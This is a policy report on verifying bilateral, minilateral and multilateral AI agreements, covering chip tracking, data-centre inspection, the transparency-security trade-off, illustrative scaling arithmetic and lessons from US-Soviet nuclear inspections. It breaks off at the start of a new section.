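# Bilateral, minilateral and multilateral AI agreements: how the number of states changes verification

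## The three kinds of agreement and what it means to verify one

In an international AI agreement, states accept common limits on artificial intelligence or commit to sharing it. Bilateral agreements are between two states, minilateral agreements are among a small group, and multilateral agreements are open to almost every state. They might cover safety tests for the largest AI models, the supply of chips, or a halt to building more capable systems. States that accept limits usually want to know whether the others are keeping to them. Checking this is called verification, and what it requires depends partly on how many states take part.

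Proposals far outnumber agreements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the international schemes for controlling AI hardware as "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage". The evidence on how verification might work therefore comes from engineering studies and arms control, where states have inspected one another's weapons for decades.

### What states might agree to, and who checks

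*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, sorts possible agreements into five families. A state may transfer knowledge, such as research on AI risks, or resources, such as chips, to another state. States may also pool resources toward a common goal, prepare together for AI emergencies, or regulate how AI is developed and used. Pooling is the easiest to verify, because a joint institution normally shows its members what it does with their contributions. A state that transfers chips, by contrast, cannot be sure how the recipient will use them later. Nobody can yet verify compliance with rules about the computations inside data centres, though Harack and colleagues think a few years of serious effort would make this possible. They expect detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons to stay very hard to verify even then.

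The prover is the state that tries to show it is complying, and the verifier is the state or body that checks. Where limits are mutual, each state is both. A verifier can learn some things without the prover's help, through satellites and spies. It needs the prover's cooperation to learn the rest, for example through declarations, inspectors' visits or sensors on the prover's equipment.

Monitoring, verification and enforcement overlap, and writers do not distinguish them consistently. Monitoring usually means gathering information, such as a power reading from a data centre. Verification adds a judgement about whether that information fits the agreement. Harack and colleagues use "verification" for both, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) extends it to some measures that prevent violations. Enforcement is how states respond to a breach. Verification and enforcement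 depend on each other. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of this problem, cooperation lasts only if players can detect and punish defection.

Some hardware can both verify an agreement and enforce it. A chip that runs only with a valid licence gives the verifier information, but it also lets somebody turn the chip off. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) advises caution with such devices and suggests requiring several parties to approve any use of the off switch.

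Baker and colleagues also divide the verifier's job into two tasks, establishing that the declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules and establishing that there are no undeclared uses. The second task is much harder because a state can open the records of a research team it has declared but cannot easily show that no other team exists. Accounting for chips helps a little, since if the total number is known, each chip with a documented use leaves one fewer for a secret project.

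### Why most proposals check chips

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute, meaning the specialised chips and the processing they supply. Most detailed verification proposals rely on checking the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons. First, training a leading model takes a great deal of compute, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Second, large clusters of chips are easy to spot. Third, suppliers can withhold chips more easily than files, which anyone who has them can copy. Fourth, inspectors can count chips and measure their output. Fifth, few firms control them, and one, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

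The alternatives, data and algorithms, look worse. A state might lock a dataset away under supervision, but it would struggle to show that it had kept no copy. Algorithms can be extremely sensitive secrets, and controlling them means controlling the people who know them, which Harack and colleagues think is probably infeasible.

Because the supply chain is concentrated, governments could also, in principle, stop production if tracking new chips failed. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that one firm, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print them.

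Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to their corporate owners, but its catalogue of large data centres gives locations for only 15%. The catalogue relied on public sources and ignored small sites, so an intelligence agency would surely do better. Still, satellites reliably pick out only facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If dangerous capabilities come to need less compute than that, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail.

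Chip controls also miss a lot of research. Scher cites an analysis which found that developers had used less computing capacity than eight H100s to work out about half of the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known method would reliably find every cluster that small. Researchers at the frontier would still need bigger and more visible machines, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale. But if an agreement checked only chips, algorithms could keep improving, and a violation would need less compute as they did.

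The tools are not ready either. The UN board found that experts disagreed widely on whether verification features built into chips could work between states. Optimists said reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists called it impossible.

### The transparency-security trade-off

A state with no banned weapons may still refuse inspectors. An inspector who visits a military base to confirm that it complies also sees how the base is defended, and a rival can use that knowledge. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this transparency-security trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control.

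Coe and Vaynman start by observing that arming is expensive, and that two states could in principle negotiate the outcome an arms race would produce and save the money. Fear of secret cheating is the usual explanation for why they don't, but Coe and Vaynman find it incomplete because a state can always make its arming visible by letting the other side look. They ask why states so often refuse to do this.

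In their model, state B might arm and state A might respond, by anything from sanctions to war. B can stay closed, which leaves A with spies and satellites, or open up to monitoring. In each period B can pay a cost $k$ to try to arm, and succeeds with probability $\lambda$. If B tries and fails, A detects the attempt with probability $\tau_c$ when B is closed. A deal with a closed B can exist only if

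$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau_c(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k + \delta\lambda\,(W_n^B - V_p^B)$$

The right-hand side is B's temptation to arm. $W_n^B$ is what B could expect from a conflict once newly armed, $V_p^B$ is what B gets if the deal collapses, and $\delta$ is the weight both states give to the future. $S$, on the left, is the surplus the deal creates and the most A can offer B for complying. B loses this surplus if the arming succeeds, since A then sees the new weapon, or if A detects the attempt earlier.

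As an example with invented numbers, suppose $\delta$ is close to 1, $\lambda$ is 0.1, $k$ is 1, $S$ is 10, and B's gain from being armed is 50. The condition becomes $1 + 9\tau_c \ge 4$, so A must catch at least one failed attempt in three. If the gain is 100, A must catch at least eight in nine. The more decisive the weapon, the closer to perfect the monitoring has to be, so if advanced AI is decisive, an agreement on it would need near-perfect monitoring.

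Opening up raises the chance of detecting cheating, but it can also improve A's prospects in a war. Coe and Vaynman show that without this second effect, some workable deal would always exist, however strongly B was tempted to cheat. With it, past some point A would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. Monitoring therefore has to be good enough to deter B but limited enough that A still prefers to keep the deal. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions, and no deal is possible.

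Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow it. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, and the most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count. In the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own. The arms races in these three periods account for almost 40% of all global arming over two centuries, though this figure does not measure how much of that arming the trade-off explains.

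*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg 2025) argues instead that China and Russia do not want the stability the United States wants, and that these opposed aims rule out meaningful arms control. Coe and Vaynman also assume that the two sides' interests conflict, but they still find deals that leave both better off, provided the monitoring is good enough and safe enough. Trachtenberg's argument defeats theirs only if a rival would prefer racing to a deal that gave it the same position with fewer resources. A state confident of winning the race might think that way, although in Coe and Vaynman's model it would hold out for better terms.

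AI has some of the features that make the trade-off severe. The same chips serve civilian and military users, and a data centre may hold both company and state secrets. Armed forces may not want a rival to know where their chips are. But private firms own much of the hardware, and Coe and Vaynman expect inspections of civilian firms to be less damaging to a state than inspections of its bases.

Harack and colleagues hope to reduce the trade-off with technology. If a device could reveal only whether a computation obeyed the rules, inspection would give a rival nothing to exploit. One candidate is confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips that lets two sides run an agreed test without seeing each other's data. Another is a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. The UN board doubts that confidential computing would withstand every attack a state could mount. *Better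 Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns more generally that technology that improves monitoring can also improve espionage, which may make agreement harder.

### Three kinds of agreement

A party is a state, or a body such as the European Union, that an agreement legally binds. States that adopt a non-binding text are participants. A bilateral agreement has two parties. A minilateral agreement is among a small group, chosen because its members matter most to the problem. In law, a multilateral agreement is any agreement among three or more parties, but Harack and colleagues reserve the term for agreements that aim at broad or universal participation. From here on, it means an agreement open to most states. An agreement is near-universal when most of the world's states have joined it.

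The number of legal parties to a treaty has practical consequences. For example, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has one rule for a serious breach of a two-party treaty and a more complicated rule for a serious breach of a treaty with more parties.

In his 1992 essay *Multilateralism*, the political scientist John Gerard Ruggie objected that counting states misses what is distinctive about multilateral agreements. His main example is the trade system that Hjalmar Schacht designed for Nazi Germany in 1934. Germany negotiated separately with each partner over which goods to exchange, in what quantities and at what price. Even if these deals had covered the whole world, the system would still have been bilateral, because each deal was independent of the others and Germany could discriminate among its partners. Under GATT, the postwar trade regime, pairs of states also negotiated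 tariff cuts, but members had to extend each cut to all the others, which for Ruggie made the regime multilateral.

In Ruggie's account, multilateralism means coordinating three or more states through general rules of conduct, which apply to a class of actions whoever is involved. An arrangement between two superpowers therefore cannot qualify, and neither can one among three or more states that lacks such rules.

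This matters for verification because it affects how many rulebooks inspectors need. If twenty states agree together that inspectors may visit any data centre above a certain size, they need one rulebook, and an inspector trained for one country can work in the others. If the same twenty sign separate chip deals with the United States, each on its own terms, there are twenty rulebooks, and compliance with one deal reveals little about compliance with another.

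Minilateralism comes from dissatisfaction with negotiations among large numbers of states. The political economist Miles Kahler coined the word in 1992, according to *New Multilateralism* (2021), and the journalist Moisés Naím made it popular. In his 2009 column *Minilateralism*, Naím complained that large negotiations had produced almost nothing since the mid-1990s. He proposed inviting "the smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact". He called this the magic number and estimated it for each issue. It was about 20 for climate change, because the top 20 polluters emitted 75% of greenhouse gases, and 21 for nuclear proliferation.

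Naím expected excluded countries to call this undemocratic, and answered that small deals should be open to any state willing to accept their rules. A practical difficulty is that the magic number depends on what an agreement covers. An agreement on making AI chips would need the few places that host the critical factories, including Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state. An agreement on using the chips would need the states with large data centres, which is a different list.

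### Four numbers behind the label

A report that sixty states have signed something gives the number of parties. Verification depends at least as much on three other numbers.

Verification depends on three numbers besides the number of parties. The first is how many parties have anything for inspectors to check. In a near-universal agreement on large AI data centres, most might have nothing. The second is how many states are entitled to inspect, which could be all the parties, only some, or none if a standing international inspectorate does the work for everyone. The third is how many states outside the agreement have the chips, skills and power supply to do what it forbids. These numbers can change while the list of parties stays the same. If the compute needed for a violation falls, as Koopmanschap and Barten think it may, more parties will have something to inspect and more outsiders will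 be able to do what the agreement forbids.

The START I treaty shows that the number of parties to an agreement can differ from the number of states that have the weapons it limits. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in July 1991 to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. By the end of the year the Soviet Union had dissolved, leaving its weapons in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Those four states took over the Soviet obligations through the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, which brought the number of parties to five. The missile silos had not moved, but verification took more work because the four states had to arrange among themselves for inspections to run consistently across all their territories. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also promised to give up nuclear weapons, and by the end of 1996 the last warheads there had gone to Russia. START I still had five parties,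 but only two of them had nuclear weapons. Britain, France and China also had nuclear weapons but never joined the treaty.

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 involved more states than START I, but fewer accepted limits. Seven states took part: Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the EU as coordinator. (They were participants rather than parties because the deal was a political commitment.) Only Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspected Iran's sites, and the other six states had no inspection rights of their own under the deal. The deal therefore had one prover, Iran, and one verifier, the agency, which reported to everyone else. This arrangement is close to Coe and Vaynman's two-state model, but far from multilateralism in Ruggie's sense, because the limits applied to a single named country.

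When the EU is involved, even the number of parties is uncertain. The EU belongs to the World Trade Organization alongside all 27 of its member states, but its ratification of the Paris climate agreement did not count in addition to theirs toward the total needed for the agreement to take effect. For AI, the number would probably depend on what the agreement covers. The EU could plausibly sign an agreement on commercial models itself, but its treaties leave national security to each member state, so an agreement that covered military data centres would need the 27 as parties. The sites to inspect would be the same either way, including ASML's factories in the Netherlands.

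### Where current AI instruments fall

*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of controls on AI systems already in use, describes international agreement as the setting where verification mechanisms "come into their own". Its reference cases, none of which verifies anything a state does, are the G7's Hiroshima Process, a US-UK memorandum, the summits that followed the 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park, and the network of AI safety institutes.

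The same is true of newer and larger instruments, including the dialogue and incident channel that China and the United States agreed in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The number of participants can also grow without any checking. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) records that a US-led declaration on military AI went from 47 states to 58. The Bletchley Declaration doesn't fit any of the three labels well, because 28 states is a large group but the host chose whom to invite.

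| Instrument | Kind | Participants | Legal force | Anything verified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-UK AI Safety Institute memorandum (2024) | Bilateral | 2 | Non-binding | No |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel (2026) | Bilateral | 2 | Non-binding | No |
| G7 Hiroshima Process (2023) | Minilateral | 7 states and the EU | Voluntary | No; companies report on themselves |
| Network of AI safety institutes (2024) | Minilateral | 9 states and the EU at launch | Non-binding | No |
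| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Unclear; by invitation | 28 states and the EU | Non-binding | No |
| Political declaration on military AI (2023) | Multilateral | 58 states | Non-binding | No |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Multilateral | 9 states and the EU signed on the opening day | Binding on those that ratify | No inspections; parties report on themselves |
| UN Global Digital Compact (2024) | Near-universal | The General Assembly's 193 members | Non-binding | No |

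## How the amount of checking grows with the number of states

None of these instruments includes checks on what states do, so they provide no record of how checking grows as states join. The calculations below are a starting point. They use invented rates and treat all states alike, though real states differ, so they only illustrate how the numbers grow and don't predict what would happen under any actual agreement.

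### The arithmetic for 2, 5 and 190 parties

If every party inspects every other, $n$ states have $n(n-1)$ inspection relations, counting A's inspection of B separately from B's inspection of A. Two parties have 2 relations, five have 20, and 190 have 35,910. If a single inspectorate does the work instead, there are $n$ relations, which is no reduction for two parties but a reduction of more than 99% for 190.

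Next, suppose each compliant state has a 2% chance per year of setting off a false alarm, perhaps because a clerk miscounted a shipment of chips, and that these errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

$$1-(1-0.02)^n$$

or about 4% with two parties, 10% with five and 98% with 190. Two parties would wait 25 years on average for a false alarm, while 190 would have almost four a year. This assumes a single verdict on each state. If five parties each reached their own verdict on each of the others, with the same 2% error rate, there would be 20 chances to be wrong and the yearly figure would be 33%.

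Missed violations work the other way round. Suppose the parties will tolerate a 5% chance, over the life of the agreement, that somebody cheats and gets away with it. Only capable states matter here, meaning those with enough chips, skills and power supply to do what the agreement forbids. If there are $m$ of them, each can have at most a

$$1-0.95^{1/m}$$

chance of cheating undetected. That is 2.5% each for two capable states, 1.0% for five and 0.26% for twenty. These figures combine the chance that a state cheats with the chance that inspectors miss it. If each state had a 10% chance of trying, inspectors would need to catch about 75% of attempts with two capable states, 90% with five and 97% with twenty.

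Inspectors can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before they raise one, but then they miss more real violations. A larger agreement needs lower rates of both errors, so changing the evidence threshold won't be enough. Inspectors also need better evidence about each state, which usually means more access or better instruments.

Holding the 5% total fixed makes sense if one secret project could do irreversible damage. If each violation adds only a little risk, as when a state skips an agreed safety test, the parties might accept the same violation rate per state however many of them there are. The formula assumes that states cheat independently. If they tend to cheat at the same time, for example because each suspects the others, the chance of at least one violation is lower than the formula gives, but violations come in clusters.

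Larger agreements also expose each state's secrets to more governments. If every state inspects every other, each member of a 2-, 5- or 190-state agreement opens its sites to 1, 4 or 189 foreign governments. If each of those governments had a 1% chance per year of leaking what it learned, the yearly chance of at least one leak would be about 1%, 4% or 85%.

| Illustration | 2 parties | 5 parties | 20 parties | 190 parties |
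|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection relations, everyone inspects everyone | 2 | 20 | 380 | 35,910 |
| Inspection relations, one inspectorate | 2 | 5 | 20 | 190 |
| Yearly chance of at least one false alarm (2% per state) | 4% | 10% | 33% | 98% |
| Undetected cheating allowed per state, if all are capable (5% in total) | 2.5% | 1.0% | 0.26% | 0.03% |
| Foreign governments that see each state's sites, everyone inspects everyone | 1 | 4 | 19 | 189 |

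Counting the states that receive inspection information probably overstates the military risk of a large agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspection is dangerous because a rival could exploit what it learns in a war. An agreement between the United States and China would already expose each to such a rival, and including Norway would add little to that risk. But any government with a competing firm could use commercial secrets. The United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, a multilateral treaty, over concerns about proprietary information (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

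### Where the chips are

The formulas assume the same amount of work for every state. But the work of inspection depends on how many buildings inspectors must visit, and most states have few data centres that an AI agreement would cover.

The most detailed recent inventory of AI data centres comes from Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*. To estimate emissions, they catalogued 9,946 data centres of all kinds from public evidence and identified those geared to AI. The United States had 67% of the AI capacity in 2024. From published expansion plans, they project 391 AI facilities with a combined capacity of 48.5 gigawatts in 2030. The United States would have 73% of that capacity, China 5% and the United Kingdom 3%, and the ten largest national markets together would have 93%.

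On these figures, an agreement between the United States and China would cover 78% of the world's AI data-centre capacity in 2030. Extending it to 190 parties would multiply the number of parties by 95 but the capacity to be checked by only about 1.3. The number of sites would probably grow by a larger factor, because the four largest campuses, which together hold about a fifth of projected world capacity, are all American and sites elsewhere tend to be smaller. That factor would still be far smaller than the growth in $n(n-1)$.

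Public evidence may understate China's share. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses a different method, based on customs and production records, and puts China's share of the AI compute acquired since 2022 at about 10%, including chips it made itself, and the American share at 72%. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news story on the same data. Measured in chips instead of computing power, China's share is about 18%, because China relies more on weaker chips. An inspector who has to count and tag each chip would therefore have nearly twice as much to do in China as its share of computing power implies.

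An agreement among the ten largest markets would leave 7% of capacity unchecked in 2030, or about 3.4 gigawatts. At 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100s, that is enough to power more than three million H100s, or about 340 clusters of 10,000, the smallest size that satellites reliably detect.

Chipmaking is more concentrated than chip use. TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, and 何 reports that nearly all of them go through packaging in Taiwan, which is why they can be traced through customs records. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main domestic supplier, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Checking new chips at their source therefore depends on access in a few places, above all Taiwan, whether the agreement has five parties or 190.

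A chip's location, its owner and its user can each connect it to a different state. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and some of it is abroad. In the sample behind *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), American firms operate 18% of the data-centre projects outside the United States, but those projects account for 48% of the investment. For AI projects, the figures are 27% and 56%. A chip's users may also be in another country, since many large clusters rent out capacity through the cloud (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025). For example, Chinese customers can generally rent compute outside China under current US export controls, according to Epoch AI.

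A single data centre in Malaysia might therefore involve three governments. Malaysia would have to let inspectors in, an American company might hold the records, and a Chinese customer might be running the computation. Checking a limit on how many chips a country hosts could require only Malaysia's cooperation, but checking a limit on what states compute might require cooperation from all three governments.

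Liu and Turobov (2026) find a similar split in *AI supply chain country report*, which divides the supply chain into 137 positions. Swiss companies are linked to nine of these, but only one of the nine involves production or operations in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies are linked to one, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link shows government control. The number of states that matter to an inspector thus depends on whether one counts hosts, owners or users, and no published count covers all three.

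### What a new member can bring

A state with few chips of its own may still be a place to hide them or a route for smuggling them. Chips often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user. Each sale is an opportunity for diversion, as Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

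Comparing a second country's records with the first's can reveal possible smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz argues in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that smuggling on that scale could explain the gap. Trade figures can also disagree because two customs offices classify or value the same goods differently, so the gap needs to be investigated. A treaty could oblige Malaysia to open the shipping and company records behind its totals. Without those records, investigators would not know which firms to look at.

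Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (an H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip). The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. If the United States and China limited their chips without the cooperation of the countries that smuggled chips pass through, they would struggle to establish how many chips China already had.

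Records also limit how many chips a cheat could be hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten think determined tracing might leave around a million of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count without a known owner, which sets a rough ceiling on the size of any hidden cluster. If a new member accounted for 200,000 of those million chips, the ceiling would drop to 800,000 for every party, even those that never inspected the new member. In this respect, a larger agreement can need less verification than a smaller one.

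When a state joins an agreement, better detection methods may also become available. Koopmanschap and Barten note that aircraft need access to a state's airspace and that monitoring electricity use depends on the utilities. Members can arrange both, but if an outsider refuses, the other states must rely on satellites and spies.

Inspectors can secure these benefits without treating every member like a leading AI power, and treating them all that way could make verification worse. Suppose ten of 190 members are capable of cheating. Each of the ten has a 5% chance per year of cheating, inspectors catch 80% of violations, and any state they test has a 2% chance of a false alarm. If they test only the ten, about two alarms in three are real. If they apply the same test to all 190, they catch no more violations, and only about one alarm in ten is real. Customs records and a right to visit if something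 looks wrong would probably be enough for a member without data centres. However, this approach is difficult because the list of capable states can change.

### Why more states may become capable

By a common estimate, better algorithms and data cut the compute needed to reach a given capability about threefold a year. If a violation now takes a cluster of 100,000 H100s, it would take 33,000 after one year, 11,000 after two, and 3,700 after three. After eight years it would take about 16, the most that the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) allows in one place without monitoring. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but in a little over two years the cluster would already fall below 10,000 H100s, where satellites stop being reliable.

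Finished models show signs of the same trend. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Parameters are not the same as training compute, and a few benchmarks don't cover everything a model can do, so this doesn't show that the compute needed for a violation has fallen 90-fold.

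States are also buying more compute. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If a state's stock grew that fast while the compute required fell threefold a year, the gap would shrink by a factor of 7.5 each year. A state with a thousandth of the necessary compute today would then have enough in about three and a half years, though it would still need the engineers and the electricity.

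More states can become capable of a violation even while compute stays concentrated. Xie and colleagues project that AI data centres will use 4.7 times as much electricity in the United States in 2030 as in 2024, but 8.1 times as much in Malaysia and 9.7 times as much in India. Malaysia and India start from a small base and will remain far behind the United States. But a violation takes a certain amount of compute, not a certain share of the world's total, so more states can reach that amount even if the American share rises.

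How much it matters that other countries catch up depends on what the agreement forbids. If the leading states may keep developing AI under common safety rules, a country that reaches today's frontier in three years will then be three years behind, and probably won't threaten anyone's lead. It may still be dangerous if the worry is misuse, such as help with making weapons. If the leading states have agreed to stop, the others are catching up with a fixed target. Scher and colleagues expect that the next closest actor would undermine a halt binding only the United States and China, likely within a couple of years. Restrictions on research might slow this down, but Koopmanschap and Barten leave open by how much.

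Limits on training compute may also cover less of the problem over time. Developers can get more out of a model by giving it more compute while it answers, for example by sampling many attempts and choosing the best. According to *Beyond Training*, a capability that takes $10^{26}$ operations of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only $10^{24}$ in a model that uses more compute to answer. Inspectors would then have to watch the chips that run models as well as those that train them. The work of running a model for many users is easy to divide among separate machines, so it could be spread over many more sites than a large training run.

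### How each kind of check scales

The work of tracking new chips depends mainly on the number of factories and on how often chips change hands. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would put more effort into this than into searching for secret data centres, partly because there are so few manufacturers. They add that keeping compute centralised, for example through export controls, reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to keep working as the compute needed for a violation falls, because a record that follows each chip from the factory works equally well for a cluster of 100 chips and one of 100,000. Small thefts in transit would then matter more, though, and each country on the route adds a customs office that might miss one.

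After chips are delivered, someone has to confirm that they stay where they are supposed to be. Inspectors can visit and count them, but the cost rises with the number of sites and visits. A single inspectorate that visited each of the 391 AI facilities projected for 2030 once a year would make 391 visits annually. If 190 parties each insisted on sending their own team to every facility abroad, they would make nearly 74,000.

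The alternative is to check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick enough reply shows that the chip is within a certain distance. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* concludes that this ping-based method is cheaper than physical inspection and scales better as the number of chips grows. Feldgoise told Tavenner that in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pinging did. In 2024, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that a software version would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET more recently judged the cost feasible but "non-trivial".

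CSET was studying smugglers who evade American export controls, and a state breaking a treaty would be a more capable opponent. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts the secret key stored in a chip can fake its location. A state could use a weapons laboratory's resources to extract that key. The ping also gives only the chip's location, so it cannot replace visits under an agreement that limits what chips compute. It does help preserve secrecy, because it need not reveal more than the general area where a chip is.

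Undeclared sites become much harder to find when inspectors have to look for smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. A site with 10,000 H100s usually has large water-cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building that size. A site with 1,000 has cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. If a screening method wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary data centres, inspectors would have between 3 and 13 false leads at the 10-megawatt threshold and between 100 and 300 at the 0.1-megawatt threshold. They would also have to rule out the millions of ordinary businesses with similar electricity use. Because false leads increase with the number of buildings screened, lowering the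 threshold could add far more of them than admitting another hundred states with few data centres.

Exempting small sites would save work, but it creates a loophole if developers can split a training run between them. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 5,000 chips that might contribute to a larger run, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. If the parts of a run were in different countries, each national inspection team might see only a legal amount of computing. A shared inspectorate, or at least a shared database, could add up the total and find violations that separate inspections would miss.

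The work of checking what chips are doing grows differently for each method. Baker and colleagues consider security features inside chips, devices attached to chips, and methods that rely on people. Once manufacturers have built a security feature into a chip design, it comes with every new chip, but older insecure chips may need replacing. External devices, such as network taps or power sensors, have to go into each data centre. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but they grow with the number of staff, and each country's laws affect how safe it is to speak up.

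The number of states itself affects how many times each sensor design is examined. A state will not rely on a sensor that a rival may have tampered with, so it will want its own experts to examine the design and samples of the hardware. If twenty states all insist on this, each design goes through twenty examinations, even if all the data centres are in two of those states. One examination would be enough if every state trusted the same certifier. *Beyond Training* treats bilateral and multilateral agreements as a single scenario because either kind can set up such shared certification. That is reasonable for judging whether a technology is ready, but it leaves out how much harder it may be for twenty governments than for two to agree on whom to trust.

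## Two parties: each state inspects the other

Two rivals can avoid arguing over whom to trust with inspections, because each can send its own inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union did this under several nuclear treaties, and Russia took the Soviet Union's place after 1991. These treaties are the closest precedent for a US-China agreement on AI.

### How the nuclear rivals inspected each other

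The earliest treaties used no inspectors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the superpowers at first tracked each other's missiles with satellites and presumably spies.

Inspections between the United States and the Soviet Union began with the INF Treaty of 1987, in which the two states gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They exchanged lists of every missile, launcher and base, sent teams to check the lists, and watched each other destroy 2,692 missiles by 1991. Each could also make short-notice visits, 20 a year at first, then 15, then 10. Because the treaty banned the whole class, a single missile found after 1991 would have proved a violation.

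The two states also designed checks to address specific worries. The Soviet Union was still building the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors therefore monitored the factory gate in Votkinsk for 13 years, measuring and sometimes X-raying what came out. Soviet inspectors monitored a rocket plant in Utah on the same terms. A treaty that sets common rules for 190 states has little room for provisions about a single factory. Harack and colleagues attribute the high certainty of INF verification to years of detailed negotiation and a narrow focus on one kind of activity.

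Even this two-party treaty needed seven other governments to agree to admit inspectors. The United States had missile sites in Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany, and the Soviet Union had sites in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. A US-China agreement would face the same problem with American-owned data centres abroad.

New START, in force from 2011, was harder to verify because it limited weapons instead of banning them. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. Twice a year, the two sides exchanged full data on their forces. Every missile had its own identification number, and each side notified the other when it moved or converted one. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites, such as storage depots.

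Inspectors landed in the country before they named the base they wanted to see. The hosts then told them how many warheads each missile there carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The hosts opened its nose and showed the warheads under covers, so that the inspectors could count them without learning how they were built.

A small quota of inspections can deter large-scale cheating. Suppose each of the ten base inspections examined one missile at random. If a tenth of all missiles carried extra warheads, inspectors would have a 65% chance of finding one within a year. If only one missile in 400 did, the chance would be 2.5%, but one overloaded missile hardly affects the nuclear balance. A small quota might not work as well for an AI agreement, since one hidden cluster could be enough for a dangerous project.

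Disputes went to a two-state commission, which normally met in private twice a year. It could clear up misunderstandings, but it had no neutral chair and neither side could outvote the other, so it could not overrule a state that refused to cooperate.

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia blocked their return. In January 2023 the US State Department reported that it could not confirm that Russia had stayed below the warhead limit throughout 2022. Satellites can count silos but not the warheads on the missiles inside. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, complaining that the United States wanted to visit Russian nuclear bases while helping Ukraine to attack them. He also said that future talks would have to take British and French weapons into account. Russia promised to respect the numerical limits but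 stopped sending data, and the United States then withheld its own. The treaty allowed one extension, which the two sides had used in 2021, and it expired in February 2026.

Because the agreement had only two parties, Russia's refusal ended inspections on both sides. In a larger agreement, inspectors could still have visited the other members, but would have learned no more about Russia.

### Why each side prefers its own inspectors

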